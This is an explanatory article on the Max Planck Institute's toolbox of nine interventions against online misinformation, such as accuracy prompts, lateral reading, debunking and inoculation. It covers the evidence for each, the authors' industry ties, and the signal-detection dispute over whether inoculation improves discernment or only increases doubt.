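# The Max Planck toolbox of interventions against online misinformation

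## What is the toolbox, and who made it?

The toolbox of interventions against online misinformation is a public catalogue of nine ways to help people recognise false or misleading content and avoid sharing it. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2024) present it in *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation*, a nine-page review article in Nature Human Behaviour. A free website gives the details in searchable tables covering 81 scientific papers. Anastasia Kozyreva, who led the work, is a cognitive scientist in Berlin. She belongs to the Center for Adaptive Rationality, which is part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

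The nine types of intervention in the toolbox are accuracy prompts, friction, social norms, inoculation, lateral reading and verification strategies, media-literacy tips, debunking and rebuttals, warning and fact-checking labels, and source-credibility labels.

Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky (2023) report in *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* that, by most estimates, political misinformation makes up only 0.15% to 6% of people's news diet. They still treat it as a serious policy problem because it can change what people do. They cite research in which false claims, compared with factual information, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19 by more than six percentage points. Platforms can remove such content or show it to fewer people, but that raises worries about free speech. In *Empowering Individuals* (2024), which announced the toolbox, the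 Max Planck Institute for Human Development presents the nine interventions as an alternative that equips readers to deal with misinformation without restricting speech.

### Terms and categories

In the toolbox, "misinformation" covers disinformation, fake news and false or misleading information generally, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive, according to *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the article. Some other researchers reserve the word for content that people create and share without malice, and call deliberate falsehoods disinformation. Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky don't rely on that distinction because outsiders can rarely tell what a poster intended, and because a false claim can have the same effect on a reader either way. The second reason is stronger for this catalogue,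 since its measures act on readers.

Intent matters to governments, though. The European Commission recommends rebuttals and media literacy for falsehoods that people spread innocently, and other means, including government action, for malicious campaigns. By that division, most of the toolbox addresses honest mistakes, although a teacher could also use it against propaganda.

Individual-level interventions act on people's beliefs, skills or sharing behavior. System-level interventions change the information environment through platform design, content moderation, ranking algorithms or regulation. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, describe them as tackling the supply of misinformation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, gives two practical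 arguments for individual-level interventions: they have fewer consequences for freedom of expression, and they depend less on technology companies being able and willing to act.

That last argument holds for only part of the toolbox. Anyone can learn lateral reading, which means judging a source by looking up what others say about it, but a warning label appears in a news feed only if the platform puts it there. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, debunking, accuracy prompts and fact-checking labels need experts, policymakers or platforms to carry them out. An "individual-level" measure acts on individuals, but someone else may have to run it.

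The authors sort the nine types into three categories according to what each one targets:

- Nudges target behaviour. A nudge changes how a choice is presented and so steers people without forbidding any option.
- Boosts and educational interventions target competences. A boost builds a skill that people can then use on their own.
- Refutation strategies target beliefs. They show that a claim or argument is false or misleading, before or after people meet it.

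The Berlin group has long been interested in the distinction between nudges and boosts. Ralph Hertwig, who directs the Center and is one of the toolbox's authors, co-wrote the definition of boosts that Roozenbeek and van der Linden quote: they "improve people's competence to make their own choices". Critics of nudging say it does too little for personal autonomy, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* presents boosting as the approach that strengthens people's own judgement. However, boosts are voluntary, so they don't help people who don't want to learn, while a nudge reaches everyone who opens the app.

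The Decision Lab's *The Misinformation Mitigation Toolbox* describes a toolbox diagram in which friction, social norms and accuracy prompts are nudges, lateral reading and media-literacy tips are boosts, and debunking and rebuttals are refutation. The remaining types, inoculation and the two kinds of label, fit more than one category. Inoculation refutes a weakened example of a misleading argument in advance, but it aims to give people a lasting ability to spot such arguments. A fact-checking label contradicts a claim and also changes how the post looks at the moment of sharing.

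Other experts group the interventions differently. Roozenbeek and van der Linden use four categories, adapted from an earlier scheme of Kozyreva's. They place inoculation under boosting and put content labels in a separate category. The categories are best treated as a way to organize interventions, since nobody has shown that one arrangement predicts effectiveness better than another.

### What a visitor to the website finds

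The site centers on two tables. The conceptual overview describes the target and scope of each type of intervention and gives examples. The evidence overview is much longer and lists individual papers, with columns for the sample, the experimental paradigm (the kind of task participants did), the study design, the outcome measures, the main findings and any test of how long the effect lasted. Clicking a row shows more about the methods, the effect sizes, the full reference, the abstract and, where one exists, a link to the open data. Separate pages hold selected examples and a world map of the countries where researchers ran the studies.

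One paper in the evidence table is a 2020 experiment on media-literacy tips by Andrew Guess and colleagues, with samples from the United States and India. It used a headline discernment paradigm, in which participants judge true and false headlines. Some participants first read a short set of tips, such as checking the credibility of the source, and the outcome was how well people then told true news from false. Roozenbeek and van der Linden report that the tips worked in both countries, but in India only among highly educated participants. The tips had no effect in a sample from a mostly rural area. An Indian education ministry would most need to know these limits, which a summary saying only that the tips passed a test in India would omit. The duration column is often the emptiest part of the table because few researchers have followed up with their participants.

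The catalogue does not appear to have been updated since publication. The institute's announcement in November 2024 gave the same total of 81 papers as the article, and a copy of the catalogue's spreadsheet that other researchers used in 2025 has no reference dated after 2023. The site is therefore best read as a description of the field at the end of 2023.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The authors did not compare the interventions' effectiveness or judge how feasible each would be to put into practice. The Communication Initiative states both limits plainly, but they are easy to miss in publicity that mentions "evidence-based strategies" and an overview of "their effectiveness". The evidence table is a structured summary with no grades, rankings or scores for study quality, so a small classroom experiment and a trial across many countries each get a row.

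The toolbox doesn't rank the interventions partly because researchers have tested them on different tasks with different measures, which makes the results hard to compare. Three of the authors, Lisa Fazio, David Rand and Stephan Lewandowsky, lead a separate project to compare interventions in a single study.

Because of how the papers were chosen, the number of positive results in the table also can't be read as a success rate. At a 2024 meeting of the research project *Reclaiming individual autonomy and democratic discourse online*, Kozyreva described the toolbox as the product of an expert review by 30 misinformation researchers. An expert review relies on specialists to know which papers matter, which is quicker than a systematic review and probably catches the important work. In a systematic review, by contrast, the reviewers set their search terms and inclusion rules in advance so that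 someone else could repeat the search.

Each of the nine types of intervention has peer-reviewed evidence behind it, but not every row does. The reference list marks three entries as preprints that had not been peer reviewed, including a large experiment with a text-message course in Kenya.

The authors themselves stress a geographic gap. For many of the nine types of intervention, most of the evidence comes from the Global North (the world's richer countries). Two 2024 reviews, one by Sumitra Badrinathan and Simon Chauchard and one by Blair and colleagues, put the Global North's share of misinformation research overall above 80%.

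Parts of the toolbox are broader than that. Debunking has been tested most widely, with studies from Brazil, China, India, Pakistan, Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe, and one paper on accuracy prompts covers 16 countries on six continents. But results from poorer settings suggest that an intervention won't necessarily work wherever people use the same apps, and no one yet knows why some succeed and others fail. Roozenbeek and van der Linden report that educational interventions mostly failed among rural participants in India and Pakistan. The Kenyan course, which had about 9,000 participants, did reduce people's intentions to share misinformation, and worked best when it taught them about emotional manipulation.

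Researchers get the most from the toolbox. They can use its table to see which populations nobody has studied and as a starting point for meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies. Some have already merged its references with those of three other reviews to build a list of papers to screen.

Teachers can use lessons in lateral reading or media-literacy tips largely unchanged, and these are also the tools an ordinary internet user can adopt alone. The toolbox gives policymakers a list of options and a way to look up the studies behind each, but they have to judge cost, feasibility and fit themselves. Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky warn them that some studies use unrepresentative samples and may not generalise well enough to support a policy. Getting platforms to cooperate is also difficult. The European Union's voluntary 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation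 includes a section on empowering users, but several of the largest platforms declined to sign up to parts of it.

### The authors and their interests

The toolbox first appeared as a preprint, *Toolbox of Interventions Against Online Misinformation and Manipulation* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2022), which had 26 authors and covered 42 papers and ten types of intervention. The later journal article had 30 authors from 25 institutions and covered nearly twice as many papers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cognition in Online Environments* lists the toolbox as part of the Center's research on online environments, alongside an associated project on autonomy and democratic discourse that the Volkswagen Foundation funded from 2021 to 2025.

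In going from ten types to nine, the authors merged debunking with rebuttals of science denial, added source-credibility labels, widened lateral reading to include other verification strategies, and dropped self-reflection tools. Those tools prompt people to think about their own vulnerabilities. The Berlin group developed them to counter advertising aimed at a person's personality, which is a problem of manipulation more than of false content. The authors also dropped the word "manipulation" from the title.

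The changes to the author list fit the wider geographic reach. Jon Roozenbeek is no longer on it, and the five new authors include Ayesha Ali of Lahore University of Management Sciences, Horacio Larreguy of the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, and Haifeng Huang, who has studied rumours and their rebuttal under authoritarian rule.

Most of these people have a stake in what they catalogued. Around 40 of the roughly 80 papers in the table have at least one toolbox author among their authors. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand developed accuracy prompts. Sander van der Linden and John Cook work on inoculation, Sam Wineburg on lateral reading, and Ullrich Ecker on debunking. Fazio wrote or co-wrote both papers testing what happens when people pause to explain why a headline is true or false.

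The groups compete and check one another's work. For example, the table includes a direct replication, co-authored by van der Linden, of an accuracy-prompt experiment by Pennycook and Rand. The rival groups' agreement on a common list and a common set of columns for describing studies helps newcomers, who no longer have to piece the field together from each camp's account of itself. Such agreement is easier to reach when the list doesn't rank anyone's work.

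The toolbox also has ties to technology companies. The article discloses its authors' research funding from Google, Meta and Google Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats. Roozenbeek and van der Linden describe working with Jigsaw on a guide to prebunking (another name for inoculation and similar advance warnings) and running inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube, which Google owns.

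One of the toolbox's authors has since raised the question of how such ties affect the field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers on social media from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals, including Nature Human Behaviour. They then searched public records for any funding, employment or collaboration linking the 1,210 authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period each journal asks authors to declare. They found a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed one anywhere in the published text. Their broad definition counts collaboration with a company employee, but they also expect to have missed gifts and consulting work that leave no public trace.

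Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the papers into five topics by their shared references. Their most relevant finding for the toolbox is that industry ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, much of it experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This pattern fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies of what users do wrong to studies of the effects of their products.

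The team could not tell from the data whether companies draw scientists towards such topics or simply support scientists who already worked on them. They also did not test whether funded studies reach different findings from independent ones on the same topic, so their study gives no reason to distrust any particular row of the evidence table. It may help explain why the table includes so many individual-level experiments.

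## How does each of the nine interventions work?

Suppose Dana sees this social media post from a cousin: "STUDY PROVES IT: the stabiliser in your flu shot makes women infertile. Share before they delete this!" The post links to an article on Natural Mothers Daily, a site that sells fertility supplements. In this fictional example, the study exists, but the researchers injected rats with several thousand times the dose of the stabiliser in a vaccine, and large studies of vaccinated women have found no effect on fertility.

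Dana might share the post because she doesn't stop to ask whether it is true, because she doesn't know how to find out, or because she believes it. Nudges mostly address the first problem, boosts the second, and refutation the third. An intervention that helps with one of these problems may do little about the others.

### Nudges: accuracy prompts, friction and social norms

With an accuracy prompt, Dana would see a question in her feed, such as how accurate she thinks a headline unrelated to vaccines is. The theory is that most people care about accuracy and can often recognise a false headline when asked to judge it, but don't think about accuracy while they scroll. The question is meant to bring accuracy to mind, so that Dana applies what she already knows to her cousin's post. A platform, or a government or charity that buys advertising space, can show such prompts without deciding which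 posts are false.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 American participants. These were all the relevant experiments their group had run between 2017 and 2020, published or not, so the result doesn't depend on journals' preference for positive findings. In each experiment, some participants saw a prompt and others didn't, and everyone then rated how likely they would be to share true and false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one. The pooled estimate was a 10% reduction. Intentions to share true headlines barely changed. The gap between intentions to share true and false headlines, known as sharing discernment, grew by 72%, but this was a small absolute change because the gap was only about 0.05 to begin with.

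The pooled "accuracy prompts" also included short literacy tips and messages about social norms, which the toolbox lists as separate interventions. The most-tested version, a question about one neutral headline, reduced sharing of false headlines by 8.2%.

A prompt's effect depends on what the user already believes. For 15 of the experiments, Pennycook and Rand had separate ratings of how accurate people found each headline. The less accurate a headline seemed, the more the prompts reduced sharing of it, with a correlation of 0.77. This supports their theory about attention, but it also means that a prompt offers little protection against a convincing falsehood. If Dana finds the rat study persuasive, she can think hard about accuracy and still share the post. People also have to notice the prompt. Pennycook and Rand found no significant effect among the third of participants who failed most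 of the attention checks, although they measured attention after showing the prompts, which makes that comparison less secure.

Van der Linden and Roozenbeek replicated an earlier accuracy-prompt experiment. Their first round of data showed no effect. After they added a second round, for almost 1,600 participants in total, they found an effect about half the original size. By their calculation, a randomly chosen person who had seen the prompt had about a 54% chance of making better sharing decisions than a randomly chosen person who hadn't.

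Friction is harder to overlook because it interrupts the user. When Dana taps "share", she might first have to explain how she knows that the headline is true or false. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested this with 501 Americans and 24 political headlines, half of them true. One group rated how likely they were to share each headline, on a scale from 1 to 6. The other group, who had to type an explanation first, gave false headlines an average rating of 1.79, compared with 2.11 in the first group. The ratings for true headlines were almost identical.

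Several things could explain the result, and Fazio's experiment could not separate them. Trying to explain something can show people how little they know about it, or remind them of something relevant. The delay may also let a first impulse pass, and the request itself suggests that accuracy matters. The effect on false headlines was about half as large when participants had seen them earlier in the session, so friction would probably have less effect if Dana had already seen the infertility claim several times.

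Dana could decide to pause by herself, but only a platform can build friction into its share button. Platforms want people to share things, and few would demand a written explanation for each post. Twitter, now X, chose a lighter version. According to The Decision Lab, it asks users who repost a news article without opening the link, "Want to read the article first?" That could help when a headline misrepresents a sound article, but it would send Dana to Natural Mothers Daily, where the article repeats the false claim in more detail.

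A social-norms message tells people what others do or approve of. Dana might read, next to the post, that most responsible people think twice before sharing. People often follow others when they are unsure how to behave, and they may also want to see themselves as responsible. In *Nudging Away False News*, Andı and Akesson (2020) showed 1,003 people a false news article. Some also saw a social-norms message that warned how much false information is online. Willingness to share the article was 5.1 percentage points lower among those who saw the message. The proportion who said they wouldn't share it because it was false or inaccurate rose by 46.7%.

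Andı and Akesson used only one article, which was false, so their experiment can't show whether the message would also have discouraged people from sharing true news. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024) provide better evidence in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*. In a simulated social network with 415 participants, they combined a descriptive norm (most people do not share misinformation) with an injunctive one (sharing it is wrong). Participants who received both believed fewer false claims and told true claims from false ones more accurately. The combination may matter, since a descriptive norm alone had little effect in other experiments. A platform or campaign can deliver such messages without checking any posts, but the norm must be true and users must find it credible. Dana, for example, may not believe that most people are careful if half her family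 has shared the infertility post.

### Boosts: lateral reading and media-literacy tips

Unlike these nudges, lateral reading could help Dana find out about the vaccine and Natural Mothers Daily. If she had learned the technique, she would open a new tab and search for the site's name. Within a minute or so she might learn that the site sells supplements. Another search might turn up what fertility specialists have written about the rat study, so she would not need to understand toxicology herself.

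Lateral reading comes from professional fact-checkers. Sam Wineburg's group at Stanford found that historians and university students fell for dubious websites much more easily than fact-checkers did, because fact-checkers quickly left a site to investigate who was behind it. In the opposite habit, which the group calls vertical reading, people stay on the page and judge it by its design, web address or references, all of which the site's owner controls.

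In a sample lesson from the curriculum, Wineburg and colleagues have the teacher first read two sources vertically. One is the plain website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a .com address and prominent requests for money. The other is a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, linking to an article. Students then work in groups to search for information about each source, and discover that the foundation is a well-regarded charity and that the US Food and Drug Administration has repeatedly warned Mercola about illegal claims for his products. The features on the page would have misled them in both cases.

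*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested six such lessons in government classes across an urban American school district. It compared 271 students whose teachers gave the lessons with 228 students in ordinary classes. Both groups took tests before and after in which they judged real online material, such as a climate website funded by fossil-fuel companies. The students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the others. Stanford's own account of the study, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), reports that their scores doubled but still reached only half the possible points.

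Lateral reading takes more teaching time than a tip or prompt. Based on an earlier pilot with 441 students, the researchers decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and the teachers in the main study also needed training. In the tests, students were told to evaluate a source, whereas Dana has to decide for herself, at the end of a long day, that her cousin's post is worth checking.

Media-literacy tips are much cheaper. Dana might see a short list at the top of her feed, advising her to be sceptical of dramatic headlines, look closely at the web address and check whether other outlets report the same story. A post that says "Share before they delete this!" should then look suspicious to her. She can apply these rules of thumb to any post, and a platform, newspaper or ministry can show them to millions of people at once.

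In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a list of tips based on Facebook's advice. The tips widened the gap between how accurate people found mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated Indian one. The effect was still measurable several weeks later in the United States but had disappeared in India. The tips didn't help rural Indian participants, who also used social media far less. The lasting American effect suggests that people had learned something rather than just been briefly reminded about accuracy.

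However, the tips also made people somewhat more doubtful of mainstream headlines, though their belief in false ones fell more. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found the same side effect with cancer news, where the tips made American adults more sceptical of accurate stories as well as inaccurate ones. This is a serious drawback for health messages, because a tip that makes Dana doubt her cousin may also make her doubt the health service.

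The two boosts, literacy tips and lateral reading, partly conflict. Facebook and others advise people to examine the web address, but Wineburg's group teaches students that an address is weak evidence of reliability. Anyone can register a .org domain, for example. Tips to check other sources avoid this problem because they are in effect a brief version of lateral reading.

### Refutation: debunking and rebuttals

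If Dana already believes the claim, someone can tell her directly that it is wrong and why. The Decision Lab sets out a four-step order for this, taken from *The Debunking Handbook*, a 2020 guide by a group of researchers. Applied to the post, the steps would be:

1. **Fact:** Women who have had the flu vaccine are as fertile as women who haven't.
2. **Warning:** A misleading post claims that a stabiliser in the vaccine causes infertility.
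3. **Explanation of the fallacy:** The post relies on a study in which rats received several thousand times the dose in a vaccine. A huge dose of a substance can do harm that a tiny dose doesn't.
4. **Fact:** Studies of vaccinated women have found no effect on fertility.

People tend to believe statements they have heard repeatedly, even implausible ones. The correction therefore begins and ends with the truth and states the myth only once, after a warning.

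The explanation in the third step is meant to counter the continued influence effect, the tendency of misinformation to keep affecting people's reasoning after they have seen a correction, even if they accept it. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage cupboard, and a later one corrected it, stating that the cupboard had been empty. Many participants still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less when the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

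One explanation for the continued influence effect is that a bare denial leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event, and they fill it with the only cause they know of. Another is that the false claim and its correction both stay in memory, and the claim sometimes comes to mind without the correction. Dana might agree that the post was wrong and still feel uneasy when her pharmacist offers her a flu shot months later. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* summarises research in which warning people in advance about misleading information reduced their later reliance on misinformation but did not eliminate it. The warnings worked better when they explained the effect itself.

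Corrections change beliefs. In *How to Unring the Bell*, Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018) pooled 65 studies and found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35. The average was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had invented for an experiment, but only 0.14 for claims already circulating. A vaccine rumour that Dana has heard for years belongs to the second group.

Rebuttals use similar methods in a public argument. If a campaigner repeats the infertility claim on television, a doctor in the studio can give the facts about fertility or point out the trick of presenting the effects of an extreme dose on animals as evidence about people. Fact-checkers, doctors, health agencies and Dana's friends can all refute a claim, but somebody has to research it first, and the refutation has to reach the people who believe the claim. By then, the cousin's post may have spread widely.

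### Inoculation and labels

Inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines, tries to prepare people to resist misinformation before they encounter it. A warning that someone may try to mislead them is meant to motivate them to resist, and a refuted example of misinformation gives them arguments they can use.

A health agency could inoculate Dana against the specific claim by warning her before the flu season that posts about infertility are coming and explaining what is wrong with the rat study. But it would have to predict the rumour, and people produce new rumours faster than anyone can prepare for them. Technique-based inoculation therefore teaches people the methods that many false claims share. Dana might watch a short video about frightening language and misused studies, with a harmless example of each, and then recognise both in her cousin's post.

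*Bad News*, a browser game, takes the second approach. Players build a following as a producer of fake news and learn six techniques, including impersonation, emotional manipulation and conspiracy theories. The Decision Lab cites a test by Roozenbeek and van der Linden in which players rated the reliability of example posts before and after the game. The average rating for posts using impersonation fell from 3.00 to 2.30. The test had no control group of people who hadn't played, so the change may have had other causes.

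More recently, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the Bad News game made people better at distinguishing true from fake Indian headlines. Researchers still dispute whether inoculation improves people's judgement or mainly makes them more suspicious of everything.

Warning and fact-checking labels give a very short refutation when Dana sees the post. A banner might read "Rated false by independent fact-checkers", with a link to the evidence. On X, community notes, in which other users add context to a post, can do the same.

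The wording of a warning affects how well it works. Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed American participants headlines with different kinds of warning. Both "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags reduced belief in false headlines, and "Rated false" worked better. The effects were modest but generally held whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics. A general warning about misleading articles also reduced belief in false headlines but, unlike the specific tags, it lowered belief in true ones too.

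Specific tags need fact-checkers, who check only a fraction of what people post. Some researchers worry that users will take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Clayton and colleagues found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, but the concern is still reasonable on a platform where users expect labels.

Source-credibility labels work around the shortage of fact-checkers by rating publishers instead of individual articles. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, offers a browser extension that puts a green shield beside links to reliable sites and a red one beside links to unreliable sites. Dana would see a red shield next to a Natural Mothers Daily link even if the article had appeared five minutes earlier, but she would see no shield if her cousin had typed the claim without a link. A good rating also doesn't guarantee that a particular article is correct.

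Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's labels during people's ordinary browsing, using surveys of 3,337 Americans and browsing records from 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. The labels didn't reduce belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 either. There was only suggestive evidence of improvement among the people who had been reading the most misinformation.

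The simulation by Prike and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a different kind of label, a credibility score attached to each account, including the participant's own. The score rose or fell depending on how the account's owner responded to true and false posts. These scores were effective, perhaps because participants had their own reputations to protect. Dana can ignore a red shield without affecting her reputation. Only a platform could introduce account scores, and it would need a trusted way to decide which posts were true.

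The nine types also differ in when they act. *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions* (2023), a systematic review of 163 publications, uses timing as one of its main ways to classify interventions, along with design and whether the user has to take an active part. The table below also shows who has to act and whether someone must first check individual claims. The need for such checks largely determines how quickly an intervention can be used against a new rumour.

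| Intervention | Main target | When it acts | Who implements it | Must someone check claims first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | Behaviour | Before sharing | Platforms, advertisers | No |
| Friction | Behaviour | On tapping "share" | Platforms | No |
| Social norms | Behaviour | While deciding to share | Platforms, campaigns | No |
| Lateral reading | Competence | On meeting an unfamiliar source | Teachers, then users | No |
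| Media-literacy tips | Competence | Before or during browsing | Platforms, schools, media | No |
| Debunking and rebuttals | Belief | Usually after exposure | Fact-checkers, experts, users | Yes |
| Inoculation | Competence and belief | Before exposure | Schools, agencies, platforms | Only if claim-specific |
| Warning and fact-checking labels | Belief and behaviour | On seeing the post | Platforms with fact-checkers or users | Yes, except for general warnings |
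| Source-credibility labels | Belief and behaviour | On seeing the source | Rating firms, platforms | Usually no, but someone must rate sources |

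## How is success measured, and which interventions do best?

An intervention can count as a success if people stop believing a corrected claim, rate false headlines lower, pass a test of a skill or read better news. The toolbox article sorts research on these interventions into four paradigms, each with its own tasks and outcomes. The Communication Initiative summarises the paradigms. The examples in the last column are studies from the previous section.

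| Paradigm | What participants do | What researchers measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation correction | Read a correction of a false claim | Belief in the claim, related attitudes, and reliance on the claim when answering questions | Johnson and Seifert's warehouse fire |
| Headline discernment | Judge a mixture of true and false headlines | Accuracy ratings, intentions to share, and the gap between true and false | Fazio's pause before sharing |
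| Technique adoption | Evaluate articles or whole websites after learning a skill | Scores for using the skill, such as finding out who runs a site | Wineburg and colleagues' lateral-reading lessons |
| Field studies on social media | Go online as they usually do | Quality of what people read and share | Aslett and colleagues' test of NewsGuard |

The results come in different units: a correlation for corrections, a percentage fall in sharing intentions for accuracy prompts, and test scores for lateral-reading lessons. A statistician could put all three on a common scale by dividing each effect by the spread of scores in its sample, but they would still measure different outcomes.

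Ranking interventions across the four paradigms would mostly reflect how difficult their tests were. Corrections are tested on whether people change their belief in the claim being corrected, while accuracy prompts are tested on whether people make better decisions about headlines the prompts never mention. Students who take lateral-reading lessons are then tested on lateral reading. NewsGuard's labels faced the hardest test because they had to change what people read over three weeks of ordinary life, when most people seldom visit unreliable sites anyway.

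Researchers can disagree even within one paradigm. Walter and Murphy's pooled analysis found that corrections work moderately well. Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis, which combined several kinds of study, including studies of belief updating and of the continued influence of retracted claims, found that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler and colleagues criticized that work and maintain that corrections of science misinformation are effective. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their meta-analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

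### Better judgement or more doubt

In headline experiments, people can reject more false headlines after an intervention because they have become better at spotting them or because they have become more suspicious of all headlines. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish these effects. It provides separate measures of discernment (how well someone tells true from false) and response bias (a general tendency to answer "true" or "false").

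Suppose Dana, the vaccine-post reader from the previous section, judges a set of headlines and accepts 70% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a published plan for a pooled analysis, gives the standard formulas:

- Sensitivity: d' = z(true accepted) − z(false accepted)
- Response bias: c = −½ × [z(true accepted) + z(false accepted)]

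The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 30% becomes −0.524. Dana's sensitivity, d', is therefore 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05, and her bias, c, is 0. A higher d' means better discernment. A positive c would mean she leans towards doubt, and a negative c would mean she leans towards belief.

Now compare two imaginary interventions:

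| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Simple gap | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 | 0 |
| After intervention A | 60% | 21% | 39 points | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| After intervention B | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Belief in false headlines falls by nearly the same amount in both cases, so A and B would look about equally effective in a study that showed people only false headlines. But A makes Dana more doubtful without changing her judgement, while B improves it. Her c also rises after B because she accepts fewer headlines overall, but this does no harm, since all the additional headlines she rejects are false. A rise in c is worrying when d' stays flat, as it does after A.

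Many studies measure discernment by the simple gap, or its equivalent on a rating scale. This gives the right answer in this example, but it wouldn't if Dana's bias were stronger. If she became so suspicious that her c reached 1 while her d' stayed at 1.05, she would accept 32% of true headlines and 6% of false ones. The gap would shrink from 40 points to about 25, so she would seem less discerning even though her ability hadn't changed.

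General doubt makes people reject many true reports, because most news is true. By the estimates in the first section, political misinformation makes up at most about 6% of the news people consume. If Dana saw 1,000 items, 60 of them false, intervention A would save her from about five false beliefs but make her reject 94 more true reports. Intervention B would save her from six false beliefs without making her reject any more true reports.

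People also already tend to be too doubtful of news. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) presents results from 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons. In 203 comparisons, they made more errors on true news than on false news, usually by a small margin.

### The dispute over inoculation

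Researchers have argued about bias most thoroughly in the case of inoculation. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Participants had rated news items for reliability or manipulativeness, usually before and after playing. Most studies included a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. The original researchers compared average ratings, which mix discernment with bias.

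The reanalysis used receiver operating characteristic curves, which make fewer assumptions than d'. On a seven-point scale, for example, an analyst can count only a rating of 7 as "true", then 6 or 7, then 5 and above, and so on. Each cut-off gives the share of true items accepted and the share of false items accepted, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. Someone who becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve, whereas someone who becomes more discerning gets a curve closer to perfect performance.

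When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve the curve. Players answered "false" more often for both kinds of item. Four other research teams repeated one of the early Bad News experiments with more true tweets and found much the same. The game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's test with Indian headlines, described in the previous section, also found no gain in discernment.

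Simchon, Zipori and colleagues replied in October 2025 with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which also used signal detection theory to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and that neither increased response bias.

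The two teams used different evidence. A pool of 33 experiments can reveal a gain too small to detect in five studies of two games. The larger pool also includes videos, which may teach the techniques more directly than games do. But the videos can't fully explain the difference in results, because Simchon and colleagues report an improvement for the games as well.

The choice of news items probably matters more. If the unreliable items in an experiment are full of the techniques that inoculation teaches people to recognize, and the reliable ones are plainly written, trained participants will separate them easily. That result would show that they had learned the techniques, but not that they could tell true news from false, because true headlines online may be emotional and false ones may sound sober.

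In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford is concerned that all 33 experiments come from the inoculation researchers' own extended group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as unrealistic examples of misinformation, it would affect the whole analysis, however many participants it had. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw and praises the team's open data, open code and preregistration. The result made him more inclined to think that inoculation works, though he still sees room for doubt.

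Simchon's team also has a stake in the answer. Team member Sander van der Linden helped develop Bad News, and the toolbox article lists him and Stephan Lewandowsky, another member, among those funded by Google Jigsaw. But van der Linden has taken the criticism seriously. He, Roozenbeek and colleagues (Leder, Schellinger et al., 2025) acknowledge that the games may affect how people judge real news, and they tested feedback exercises as a remedy.

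A third pooled analysis, the preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. It covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true but no better at telling true from false. Accuracy prompts had no significant effect on either measure, while paying people for correct answers improved discernment. But only 729 people in the main analysis, and 2,711 in an extended one, had received inoculation, compared with more than 5,000 in the main analysis who had received media-literacy training. The conclusion about literacy training therefore deserves more weight than the one about inoculation.

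Inoculation seems to help people recognise the techniques it teaches. It is less certain whether it helps them tell true news from false, because the favourable evidence comes mainly from its developers, and several outside tests found only that it made people more doubtful. An independent test with calm falsehoods and emotional true stories would do more to settle the question than further experiments by the same groups with similar materials.

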